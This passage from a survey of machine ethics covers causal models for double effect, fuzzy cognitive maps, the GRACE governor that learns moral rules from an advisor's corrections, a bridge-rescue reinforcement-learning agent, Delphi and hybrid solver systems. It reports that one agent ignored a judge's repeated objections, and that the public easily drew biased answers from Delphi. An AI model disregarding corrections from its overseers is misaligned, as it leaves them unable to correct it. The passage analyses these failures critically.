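With one victim and three survivors, double effect still permits the throw. The death now counts, but the total is −1 + 3 = 2, and the others survive because he left the boat, not because he drowned. If the crew must throw three people overboard to save one, the two definitions lead to different verdicts. Under the but-for test, the three deaths do not count because all four people would have drowned anyway, so the total is +1 and the throw is permitted. Under the other definition, the deaths count, so the total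 is −3 + 1 = −2 and the throw is forbidden.

The more sophisticated definition correctly blames the crew for the deaths, but it forbids the only action that leaves anyone alive, so it does not obviously give the better answer here. A designer could keep Halpern's definition for deciding who caused a death, and compare the outcomes of acting and refraining for the fifth condition. The 2022 paper *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* instead presents a definition of causation intended specifically for moral programs.

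Whichever definition a designer chooses, someone still has to specify the causal graph. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that a HERA agent cannot revise its causal model in response to new information or a new environment. Lindner and colleagues partly address this by letting the robot learn utilities. The robot starts with several models, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities when it sees people praise or punish something.

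Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that does not know whether baking a cake is good or bad, or whether killing three people is. It begins with four equally likely models, one for each combination of good and bad. Praise is four times as likely for something good as for something bad, and punishment is the reverse. After seeing someone praise a cake and someone punish a killing, the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 that double effect permits baking the cake and 0.2 that it permits the killing. The second figure would have to be much lower for a robot that works near people. The method also leaves the arrows in the graph unchanged, and Lindner and colleagues planned to extend it to uncertain causes and intentions.

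### Influence by degrees

In a HERA model, Mr. Smith either exercises or does not, and his health cannot affect how much he exercises, because that would create a loop. A *fuzzy cognitive map* allows both degrees and loops. Each node has a value, often between 0 and 1, and each link has a positive or negative weight. The program repeatedly updates every node from the nodes that influence it until the values stop changing.

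Take a small map with made-up weights. The robot's lie has the value 1 throughout and raises exercise by 0.6. Exercise raises health by half its own value, and health raises exercise by 0.4 of its value, since fitter people find exercise easier. Exercise and health start at 0 and change as follows:

| Round | Exercise | Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
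| settled | 0.75 | 0.375 |

In *Rule based fuzzy cognitive maps and natural language processing in machine ethics*, Omari and Mohammadian (2016) built an artificial moral agent on this principle. Their maps use fuzzy if-then rules to describe how nodes affect each other, and the agent's theory combines duties with consequences. The agent decides by comparing the values at which the simulations settle. They argue that this approach suits ethics because data are often scarce and many important variables are hard to measure. They also help the agent retrieve information with latent semantic analysis, a statistical method for finding related meanings in text.

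The settled values show how strongly the lie promotes health, but not whether it does so by deceiving Mr. Smith. A map could include a node for his false belief with a negative link to the final verdict, but a high enough health value would outweigh it, as in a utilitarian sum. To find out whether the false belief was a means, the designers could hold that node at 0 and run the map again, which is a graded version of HERA's but-for test. If Mr. Smith's health then fell from 0.375 to 0.3, they would have to decide how large a drop makes something a means.

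Some maps also never settle on stable values. If exercise makes Mr. Smith tired and tiredness makes him stop exercising, the values may rise and fall indefinitely, so the designers need another rule for turning them into a decision.

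## GRACE: learning moral rules from a human advisor's corrections

A causal model contains only what its designer thought of in advance. A machine can instead start with few or no moral rules and have people correct it when it does something wrong. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose such a system, GRACE ("Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt"), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. Like Arkin's governor, GRACE restricts an agent with another job, such as delivering parcels, but it learns its rules case by case.

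### Rules that can lose

The rules follow a theory of reasons by John Horty, whose logic of agency described the two hospital robots. A reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Horty writes it as a default rule, X → Y, which supports doing Y when X is true unless a stronger reason opposes it. A default theory has three parts:

- W, the facts of the situation, including which actions exclude each other;
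- D, the default rules;
- <, a priority order, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

Suppose a hospital robot on night duty has two default rules. The quiet rule is to keep quiet if a patient is asleep, and the alarm rule is to wake the patient if there is a fire. Tonight the patient is asleep, there is a fire, and the robot cannot both wake her and keep quiet. The alarm rule has the higher priority.

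To find out what the robot ought to do, a program goes through every set of rules the robot could act on. For each set, it works out which rules are *binding*, meaning that they pass three tests:

1. The rule is triggered: its condition follows from the facts and the set's conclusions.
2. The rule is not conflicted: the facts and the set's conclusions do not rule out what it recommends.
3. The rule is not defeated: no triggered rule with a higher priority recommends something incompatible.

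If the binding rules are exactly the rules in the set, the set is stable. (Horty calls it a "proper scenario".)

| Rules the robot acts on | Binding rules | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| none | alarm | no |
| quiet | none | no |
| alarm | alarm | yes |
| quiet and alarm | none | no |

The robot should therefore wake the patient. In the second row, the alarm rule defeats the quiet rule, but the alarm rule conflicts with keeping quiet, so neither is binding. The quiet rule stays in the theory and applies again the next night. If nobody had ranked the rules, the set containing only "quiet" and the set containing only "alarm" would both be stable, and the theory would not determine which rule to follow.

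### One person on the bridge, one in the water

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) combines Horty's rules with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In the paper's example, an agent on a small grid has to carry a package from the northern shore to the southern shore as fast as possible, and the only way across the water is a narrow bridge.

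People wander around the grid and sometimes fall into the water. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can move in four directions, stay idle, or pull out a person on a neighbouring square.

An agent rewarded only for fast delivery would have no reason to stop for anyone. Baum and colleagues give it two default rules:

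- **Waiting rule:** if a person is on the bridge (B), wait.
- **Rescue rule:** if a person is drowning (D), rescue them.

Suppose the agent is at the northern end of the bridge. One person is on the bridge directly in front of it, and another is drowning further on. To find out whether the duties conflict, the program compares the next steps that fit each one:

| Duty | Next steps that fit it |
|---|---|
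| wait | left, right, up, pull out, idle |
| rescue | down |

No step satisfies both, so the program adds to W that the agent cannot do both. If the rules are unranked, there are two stable sets, and the agent picks one at random. If it picks waiting, a filter called a *shield* removes "down", and the agent can choose the best of the other five steps for its delivery. If the rescue rule has priority, "down" is the only permitted step.

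The conflict depends on where everyone is. If the person were drowning near the northern shore, the agent could move towards them without stepping onto the bridge. Both duties would then be binding, and the agent could satisfy both with a single step.

Baum and colleagues want the agent's action to be justifiable, meaning that the best reasons support it. They do not claim to know whether pushing one person to save another is right. When the rules are tied, the agent's overall duty is to wait *or* to rescue, so either choice is acceptable.

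### What a correction changes

A *moral judge* watches the agent and objects when it does something wrong. The objection has two parts, the duty the agent should have fulfilled and the reason for it. If the agent waits while someone drowns, the judge might say, "You should have rescued them, because they were drowning." The program receives this as the pair (rescue, D) and does two things:

1. It adds the rule "if D, rescue" unless it already has it.
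2. It ranks that rule above every rule the agent was acting on, which here means the waiting rule.

The next time the same conflict arises, the agent goes to the rescue. It can start with no rules and learn both this way.

Because the judge gives a reason, a single correction applies to every drowning person, not only the one on that square. Which cases the correction covers depends on how the judge words the reason. If the judge had said "because there was a person in the water", the agent would also pull out people who were just swimming.

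### A thousand deliveries

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built and tested a prototype with separate neural networks for delivering the package, rescuing people, and predicting which steps would push someone off the bridge.

Dargasz distinguishes moral goals from moral constraints. Rescuing someone is a goal, so the rescue network takes control until nobody is in the water. Under a constraint, such as not pushing anyone, the delivery network stays in control but the shield blocks dangerous steps. The waiting rule therefore becomes a rule against pushing people, and the agent may share the bridge with someone as long as it doesn't collide with them.

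The moral judge was also a program, with hard-coded rules that put rescue first. It corrected the agent for 100 episodes, and the agent learned both rules and their order. Dargasz then tested it for 1,000 episodes on a seven-by-seven grid:

- It delivered the package in all 1,000.
- At least one person was in the water in 631, and it carried out a rescue every time.
- Its duties conflicted in 44, and it pushed someone off the bridge 44 times.

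The matching figures of 44 suggest that the agent pushed people only when the judge's ranking required it, and Dargasz's check of the shield's predictions supports this. The experiment shows that one program can learn another's rules from its corrections. It did not test whether people can give corrections as consistently.

For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent using a method that rewards moral outcomes directly and calculates how much weight they need relative to delivery. This agent also delivered the package every time. People fell into the water in 874 of its 1,000 test episodes, and it rescued them without pushing anyone.

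The reward-trained agent had learned that it could let the person on the bridge move out of the way and still reach a drowning person in time. It had also learned where people fell in, and waited there. The rule-based agent made fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery before anyone fell in.

Dargasz argues that the reward-trained agent had overfitted to details of one simulation that a real river would not share. This is a good objection to waiting at the place where people fall in, but it is less convincing against letting the person on the bridge pass, since a sensible rescuer would also consider whether there was time. The rule-based agent cannot do this because its rules do not include probabilities.

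Another test shows a drawback of this. Dargasz gave a person in the water a 10% chance of drowning at each step and each collision a 50% chance of pushing someone into the water. She started every episode with the conflict on the bridge. The agent arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone into the water in 456. If one step was enough for the bridge to clear, waiting would have reduced the drowning person's chance of survival by only a tenth. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30%, the agent arrived in time in only 413 episodes but still pushed someone into the water in 450. Dargasz accepts that expected outcomes should probably affect the ranking and leaves this to future work.

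The rule-based agent did better than the reward-trained agent when the simulation grew. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four moving people, the rule-based agent made 568 rescues in the 577 episodes where somebody was in the water. Dargasz stopped the calculation of the reward-trained agent's moral weights after two hours, when it was still unfinished.

### Learning the duty but not how to fulfil it

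The judge's corrections change the agent's rules but do not retrain the networks that carry out its duties. As a result, the judge and the agent still disagreed after they had the same rules. The judge expected the agent to keep off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the agent had only learned to avoid collisions. The judge also expected it to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person.

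Sometimes the nearest person was someone the agent had just pushed in. The duty to rescue that person is contrary-to-duty, but it causes no paradox here because the rescue rule depends only on someone being in the water. The judge kept objecting in these cases, and the agent ignored the objections because its rules already matched the judge's. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to be correctable. A person who saw the agent ignore a correction would reasonably conclude that it had learned nothing.

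The agent also puts every moral duty ahead of its job. In one simulation, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent could have delivered its package on the way to the rescue by taking a slightly longer route, but it took the shortest route to the person. Dargasz thinks the detour would probably have been acceptable.

### GRACE's modules

GRACE extends the design to agents of almost any kind. Jahn and colleagues object to the usual approach, in which one trained policy determines both how an agent pursues its goal and what it refuses to do. With such a policy, it is hard to find out why the agent did something, challenge a particular norm, or verify the moral part separately. GRACE divides the work among three modules:

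- The *moral module* uses default rules to work out which types of action are permissible.
- The *decision-making module* contains the original agent, which chooses an action that serves its goal.
- The *guard* checks the chosen action against the permitted types and can block it.

If *o* is what the system currently observes, the process is:

permitted types = MoralModule(*o*)
proposed action = DecisionModule(permitted types, *o*)
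final action = Guard(proposed action, permitted types, *o*)

A *moral advisor* outside the system corrects it, like the judge on the bridge. The advisor can be a user, a committee of experts or another authority.

The modules work with actions at different levels. A *primitive action* is something the agent can do directly, such as dialling a number. A *macro action* is a sequence of primitive actions and their results, such as calling an ambulance, describing the danger and staying on the line. A *macro action type* is a class of such sequences, such as "report the risk of harm".

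Moral rules usually apply to types of action, such as reporting a danger, rather than to particular acts, such as pressing a certain button. The guard therefore has to determine whether pressing a button belongs to a permitted type. For the bridge scenario, Baum and colleagues assumed that the guard had a list of suitable next steps for every duty and position. No such list exists for conversations with patients, and Jahn and colleagues expect the guard's answer to be only probable in some cases.

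### A patient in the park

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary therapy assistant based on a large language model. (They add that they are not endorsing the hasty use of AI in therapy.) It starts with two rules:

- **Privacy rule:** if information is sensitive, protect it.
- **Wishes rule:** if the patient expresses a wish, follow it. This rule has priority over privacy.

A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so the privacy rule forbids the assistant from disclosing it. The assistant cannot send help without disclosing his location, so it does nothing. The moral advisor objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module then adds a rule that the assistant must report foreseeable harm, and ranks it above the privacy rule.

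The patient then sends a similar message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The reporting rule outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting his request, and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. That module decides to make a call, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

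The agent on the bridge settled such ties at random. Jahn and colleagues prefer to let the decision-making module choose because it can estimate how serious the danger is and whether help would arrive in time. But the module's choice also depends on the goal it was trained for. If a company had trained the assistant to keep patients talking, the module might choose not to report. When someone could die, it seems better to call a human to break the tie.

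Horty's definition of defeat also causes a problem, because the reporting rule, once triggered, defeats the privacy rule even if the assistant then decides not to report. The permitted types in the example therefore don't include protecting the patient's location. If the assistant respects his request and leaves him alone, no binding rule stops it from telling somebody else where he is. The designers could fix this with a second pass that restores any rule compatible with the assistant's choice.

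The paper on GRACE reports no test results. It cites two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Planned experiments would measure how much the moral rules reduce an agent's performance, how reliably it follows them, and how well it learns from real people.

### GenEth and the ethicists' verdicts

Michael and Susan Anderson's GenEth, the hybrid system from the first section, also learns from people's judgments, but it looks for a principle that fits many cases together. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, explain the Andersons' method with a patient who refuses to take a medicine on time. The medicine would make the patient slightly more comfortable. A reminder system has to decide whether to notify an overseer, and each option gets a score for three duties:

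| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| do not notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The Andersons take "do not notify" as the correct answer, following two biomedical ethicists. They score other cases in the same way, then use inductive logic programming, which searches for general logical rules that account for a set of examples. One of their systems learned that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

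GRACE's advisor gives a reason with each verdict, so the system can learn a rule from one case. But comparing many cases has the advantage of exposing disagreements during learning. If ethicists gave opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, no rule based on those scores could fit both.

Hooker and Kim object that this method relies on moral intuition. Experiments have found that irrelevant features of a situation can influence people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim doubt that professional ethicists do better. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. They also find it odd to base the ethics of self-driving cars on people's intuitions when the reason for building the cars is that people make mistakes.

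The Andersons would not let machines decide cases on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that not making a choice is itself a choice. The therapy assistant's mistake was doing nothing, which shows why this matters.

They also criticise the scores. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison, and 10,000 shareholders would each gain one point. To forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001. With only one shareholder, −2 would be enough, but it is hard to see why her autonomy should matter more when more people profit from violating it. GRACE avoids this problem because it ranks rules instead of adding up scores. However, a strict ranking does not reflect how much is at stake, as in the bridge example.

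Hooker and Kim propose testing whether an agent's reasons are consistent, instead of relying on intuition. An ambulance driver who is late for a meeting might turn on the siren because he can get away with it. If every driver in a hurry did this, the city would crack down and he could no longer get away with it, so his reasons fail the test. Their test resembles the Kantian rule that Singh automated.

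GRACE could use such a test to screen an advisor's reasons, but its designers would then have to accept the theory behind it. Hooker and Kim also propose a principle protecting people's autonomy, which generally counts injuring or killing someone as a violation. It would probably forbid pushing a person off a bridge to reach someone who was drowning, and so reverse the ranking that Dargasz's judge taught. Dargasz considers the ranking sound given how little the judge knew about the dangers, but acknowledges that nobody has a definitive account of sound moral reasoning. She suggests involving ethicists and starting the agent with rules that many moral theories support.

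### When advisors are wrong or disagree

Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research, and Dargasz avoided it by using a program as the judge. Under the published procedure for updating the rules, such feedback could give the agent contradictory rankings. Suppose one judge teaches the agent to rank rescue above waiting. A second judge then sees it push someone off the bridge and objects that it should have waited. The procedure adds a ranking of waiting above rescue without deleting the earlier one.

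When the duties next conflict, each rule defeats the other. The only stable set is then empty, so the agent has no duties towards either person and can carry on with its delivery. Further objections would not help, because the program ranks the judge's rule above the rules the agent was acting on, and the agent was not acting on any.

A single judge with consistent views could cause the same failure:

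1. The agent has learned only the waiting rule. Someone is on the bridge, and someone else is drowning near the northern shore, where the agent could reach them without stepping onto the bridge. The agent stays idle.
2. The judge objects that it should have attempted a rescue. The program adds the rescue rule and ranks it above waiting, although the two duties did not conflict.
3. Later they do conflict, and the agent pushes someone in. The judge, who thinks pushing people is worse than failing to rescue them, objects again.
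4. The program ranks waiting above rescue, so each rule now outranks the other.

Dargasz's tests could not reveal this problem because her judge put rescue first anyway. The designers could prevent it by recording a priority only when two duties conflict. They could also have the program ask a person what to do whenever a new correction would reverse an old one.

Bad advice is harder to detect when it is consistent. If an advisor teaches the therapy assistant that a patient's wishes always outrank reporting danger, the logic will work correctly, and the assistant will not report that a patient is suicidal if the patient objects. But the rule is written down, so another person can read it, object to it and change it.

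Learning also weakens the guarantees people can get before deploying a system. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that learn new rules, which should also check themselves while running. A designer would specify properties that must keep holding and countermeasures for when they fail. GRACE's guard also runs continuously, but it compares actions with the current rules, so it would enforce a bad new rule as strictly as a good one. Costantini's checks could cover this gap if they tested the agent's conduct against standards that the advisor's corrections cannot change.

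### When the system misses a fact

In the bridge simulation, the agent's input included whether anyone was in the water, but a real robot would have to detect this itself. If it missed a drowning person, the rescue rule would not apply and the moral module would allow the robot to continue its delivery. The guard would probably approve this, since it checks actions against the types the moral module has permitted. The therapy assistant has a similar problem if a patient says goodbye in an unusual way without mentioning self-harm.

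The closest test in Dargasz's thesis involves two bridges. She trained the agent with a person standing permanently on the left bridge, then moved the person to the right one. The agent had the rule against pushing people, but its collision-prediction network did not detect the danger on the right bridge. The agent pushed people 438 times in 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict. Retraining the collision network stopped the pushing, but the agent then completed only 586 deliveries because its delivery network still directed it to the blocked bridge. It went back to delivering every package only after Dargasz retrained the delivery network too.

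Corrections are poorly suited to this kind of mistake. If the robot overlooks a drowning person, the advisor will tell it that it should have rescued them because they were drowning. But the robot already has that rule, so at most the correction will raise the rule's priority, and the robot will overlook the next person too. GRACE's moral module is designed to determine whether its own list of permitted actions was wrong or another module failed to follow it. When the system has missed a fact, the list is wrong even though the rules are right, so the designers would need to improve the robot's perception rather than its rules. Jahn and colleagues point out that the advisor usually sees only part of the situation. If the advisor overlooks the drowning person too, they won't correct the robot.

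## Delphi and after: taking moral knowledge from text

A human advisor teaches GRACE one rule at a time, and the ApplE ontology contains only what its builders entered by hand. People have already written down millions of moral opinions, and Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, learned from a large collection of them. A user described a situation in ordinary English, and a neural network returned a short judgment such as "it's rude". Delphi had no written rules and did not simulate outcomes.

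### A textbook of everyday judgments

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) calls Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, a "moral textbook". It contains about 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They come mainly from four older datasets:

| Dataset | Judgments | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | rules of thumb for everyday situations |
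| Moral Stories | 144,000 | short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | online posts that may express prejudice |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | clear-cut everyday cases |

The researchers converted all of this into questions and answers, and used a program to generate opposites. For example, the program turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi learned to reject.

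Delphi started from a language model with 11 billion parameters that was already trained on common-sense questions. Moral judgments often depend on common-sense knowledge. To judge whether a child may touch a socket with a coin, a program has to connect sockets with electric shocks.

Delphi's answers changed with the details:

| Situation | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| killing a bear | it's wrong |
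| killing a bear to save a child | it's okay |
| killing a bear to please a child | it's wrong |

A designer who wrote these verdicts as rules would need a ban on killing bears, an exception for rescues, and some way to stop the exception from covering killing a bear to please someone. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports a test of Delphi on 259 situations with varying amounts of context. Adding details to a simple situation always shifted Delphi's judgments in the same direction as people's, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5% of cases.

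The journal version gives two reasons for learning from examples. General rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and there may be no conclusive way to resolve this. Examples from many people also leave less room for the researchers' own moral views. John Rawls, from whom Welsh took the idea of lexical priority, had similarly suggested in 1951 that philosophers could discover people's underlying principles by collecting their judgments on many cases.

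### What the accuracy figure measured

In the main test, Delphi judged situations from the Norm Bank that were not in its training data. Its answers agreed with crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time:

| Model | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 60.2% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3, with examples | 82.8% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

GPT-3 with examples did better than the newer GPT-4 without them, and Delphi reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of its data. Both results suggest that part of Delphi's lead came from learning the kind of answer crowdworkers gave, rather than from better moral knowledge.

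The scores in the table come from models that are now several generations old, and researchers have moved on to other tests. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 studies of moral competence in language models. In several of them, judges rated a model's moral reasoning as equal to or better than people's in particular contexts. Studies of whether models judge similar cases alike have had more discouraging results. The survey gives no single score comparable to Delphi's 92.8%, and its searches ended in July 2025, so it does not cover the newest models.

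Snoswell and colleagues also question this kind of score. Three-quarters of the studies they surveyed compared a model's verdicts with reference answers, often from crowdworkers. But reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is often no correct answer to match. They recommend checking instead whether a model gives verdicts within a reasonable range, can justify them, and is consistent.

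### Odd answers and biased ones

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries and soon found its weak points. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi found it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children and okay to spend $15 million, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* recounts that the researchers themselves noted trouble with illegal acts. They wrote that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, though an emergency might.

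Visitors also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers with little effort. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days, and users later had to accept terms before they could ask anything.

Jiang and colleagues measured Delphi's bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences, most often when they were about poor or homeless people. The researchers counted every disagreement as bias, but "have the right" can also describe the world as it is, and in some countries the description would be false. When they changed the wording to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%. This wording is a better test of moral bias, and Delphi still failed it for some groups, including homeless people and people from North Korea.

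The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans, which also affected the answers. Delphi correctly labeled a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes the more basic objection that Delphi is normative in practice because it gives verdicts on any situation. Its designers had presented it as descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people would say about an action. A description can also report that people disagree, but Delphi's training turned conflicting judgments into one answer. Nobody has shown that an average of conflicting moral views is sound.

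The 2025 version concedes much of this, concluding that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions and that learning from examples needs correction by principles. Rawls had reached a similar view by 1971. Retraining Delphi on 78,131 queries from the public, with corrected answers, reduced the 1.3% disagreement to 0.7%. The researchers also tried adding a separate reasoner.

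### A graph of judgments

The resulting system, Delphi-Hybrid, builds a small graph for each situation. Its nodes are moral judgments, rather than people and things as in most knowledge graphs. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it works as follows:

1. It splits the sentence into parts ("shooting a bear", "save your child") and generates paraphrases.
2. Delphi labels each of these good, neutral or bad.
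3. Another language model lists common-sense implications, such as that the shooter wanted to protect someone. Rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", use these to produce further labels.
4. The program links pairs of labels that violate a logical constraint, for example by contradicting each other.
5. A solver decides which labels to keep, and the majority among them determines the verdict, which here is neutral.

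The solver handles a *maximum satisfiability* (MaxSAT) problem. When a set of conditions cannot all be met, it finds the choice that meets those with the highest total weight. Keeping Delphi's label for the original sentence adds 3 points, and keeping a label from a rule adds 1. Each linked pair also adds 1 if the solver does not keep both of its labels. Dropping Delphi's original label therefore raises the total only if that label clashes with at least four labels the solver keeps.

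Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on difficult queries from the public and fell by 2 points on the Norm Bank. The gain is modest, but people can now see which judgments led to a verdict and change a rule they disagree with.

### Separating the reader from the judge

Delphi-Hybrid still relies on a neural network for moral judgments. In many other hybrids, the language model only converts text into a structured form. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) describes how the model can extract facts from text and store them in a knowledge graph, or translate the text into logic for a reasoner to solve. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning over rules, supplies reference solutions in the logic programming language Prolog that produce an answer when run.

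A language model can also draft the rules. In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), an expert describes a planning task and names general principles such as privacy. The model proposes specific rules, the user reviews and ranks them, and an ordinary planner applies them.

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a hybrid method to settle disputes on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters choose one of four labels, which amount to "you are at fault", "you are not at fault", "nobody is" and "everybody is". After 18 hours, the forum adopts the label of the most upvoted comment. Munir and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on the quality of the arguments instead.

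They chose 600 posts on which commenters were sharply divided. GPT-5.1 reads each comment and answers four yes-or-no questions about the person who wrote the post. Did they cause harm? Did they intend it? Did they show empathy? Did they apologise? It also rates the comment from 1 to 5 on five qualities, which determine its weight:

- for harm and intent: (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias
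- for empathy and apology: (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias

Suppose a post has three comments:

| Comment | Harm? | Justification | Deliberation | Freedom from bias | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 5 | 4 | 5 | 45 |
| B | no | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| C | no | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

A MaxSAT solver called Z3 then looks for the answers that contradict the least weight. Here it concludes that there was harm, by 45 to 32, although two of the three commenters disagree. A fixed table turns the four answers into a verdict:

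| Harm | Intent | Empathy or apology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | you are not at fault |
| yes | yes | either | you are at fault |
| yes | no | yes | nobody is at fault |
| yes | no | no | everybody is at fault |

The solver does less than Munir and colleagues suggest. Z3 gives each question the answer with more weight behind it, which a spreadsheet could also do. They credit it with making the verdicts logically coherent, but none of its constraints links one question to another, so the four answers cannot contradict each other. They also claim that one expert comment with a weight of 50 would prevail over ten poor ones with a weight of 5 each, but the ten also total 50, so the result is a tie.

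### Stricter verdicts

The program changed the forum's verdict on 372 of the 600 posts (62%), usually from "not at fault" to "at fault". In one case, the writer had called a man a creep and slammed the door on him. The most popular comment took the writer's side, but several careful ones pointed out that the man was autistic and that the writer could have avoided hurting him.

To check the verdicts, Munir and colleagues had reviewers judge 50 of the posts without seeing either answer. The reviewers agreed with the program 86% of the time. The paper mentions three reviewers in one place and "single reviews per post" in another, so it is unclear how many people judged each post.

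The 62% figure compares the program with a single top comment. Counting every comment equally might have changed many of the same verdicts, so the result does not show how much the quality ratings contributed.

The table may also account for some of the strictness. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient deliberately causes an injury, and would be at fault under the table if the model recorded that injury as harm. Munir and colleagues mean "harm" to cover only unjustified harm, so GPT-5.1 has to judge whether an injury was justified every time it reads a comment. This is a substantial moral judgment, although this part of the system was only supposed to read the comments.

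The program also depends on people having judged the situation already. A robot alone with a patient would have no comments to weigh.

### Norms that people can read

*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, also aims to learn from what people say, but stores the result in a readable form. A norm has three parts: a status such as obligatory, optional or impermissible, a behaviour, and a context. "Don't yell in the library" becomes

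Impermissible(yell, in the library)

The norm also covers yelling loudly, because yelling loudly is a kind of yelling.

The program also records who believes each norm it learns. Suppose Karli said weeks ago, "Do not help me cook", and now says, "Help me cook these vegetables." The program has to work out what she wants now. Olson builds on two common principles: a more recent norm takes priority over an older one, and a more specific norm over a more general one. Both principles favour helping with the vegetables. The two norms conflict only about vegetables, so the older one can still apply to the rest of the meal.

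Olson uses a mathematical theory of evidence to learn what a whole group believes. The theory allows for unreliable speakers and ambiguous statements. For example, "It's good to bring a gift" could mean that a gift is obligatory or merely welcome. Olson can treat the remark as evidence that one of these meanings is correct, without dividing that evidence between them.

A further step determines which of these norms the agent should adopt. Olson's cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that spread hate on Twitter. In Olson's design, a program can record that a group believes in slavery but reject that belief because it conflicts with moral principles the designers supplied. Delphi answers "it's okay" without specifying who thinks so, and it has no separate step for rejecting a popular view.

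Olson distinguishes explainability from inspectability. A system is explainable if it can give a readable justification for its output, and inspectable if people can trace the steps that actually produced the output. A language model can easily generate a justification, but that justification may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

The drawback is limited coverage. Olson tested the part that learns norms from language on 105 sentences in a restricted form of English, while the Norm Bank has 1.7 million judgments. People also have to choose the moral principles that filter the norms, which brings back the difficulties of writing a moral code by hand.

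### Correct reasoning from wrong facts

A reasoner's verdict can only be as good as the facts it receives. Munir and colleagues had people check GPT-5.1's reading of 400 comments, and 81% passed. The model's justification was insufficient in 10%, and it attributed something to the wrong person in 7%.

In the example with three comments, one such mistake reverses the verdict even though Z3 makes no error. If comment A actually said that the writer's sister, not the writer, had caused the harm, a correct reading would put all 77 points against harm, and the writer would not be at fault.

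Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comments, but systematic ones do not. If the model regularly reads blunt language as intent to harm, more comments will only make the wrong answer look more certain. When a program reads a single report, even its random mistakes do not cancel out. If a verdict depends on five facts and the model gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right only about 77% of the time.

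Knowledge graphs do not solve this problem. Belova and Xiao (2025) found in *GraphMERT* that graphs built by off-the-shelf language models are unreliable, partly because the models invent relations. To address this, they trained a small model specifically to extract a graph.

Designers can catch some mistakes automatically. *VERUS-LM* (2025) describes a system that checks whether the extracted statements can all be true together. This check would catch a medical record that lists a patient as both allergic and not allergic to penicillin, but it would miss an error that contradicts nothing else in the record. If a doctor's note says that the patient's mother is allergic and the model records the allergy as the patient's, the reasoner would validly infer from this false premise that the patient must not have penicillin.

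*CPUNeSy* (2026), a paper on controlling what a model writes into such a system, warns that a model can misread a clinical note or a contract even when the later reasoning passes verification. It recommends showing users the source text behind an answer and marking answers that nobody has checked. Showing the source text would help with the allergy, because a nurse could see the word "mother" in the note.

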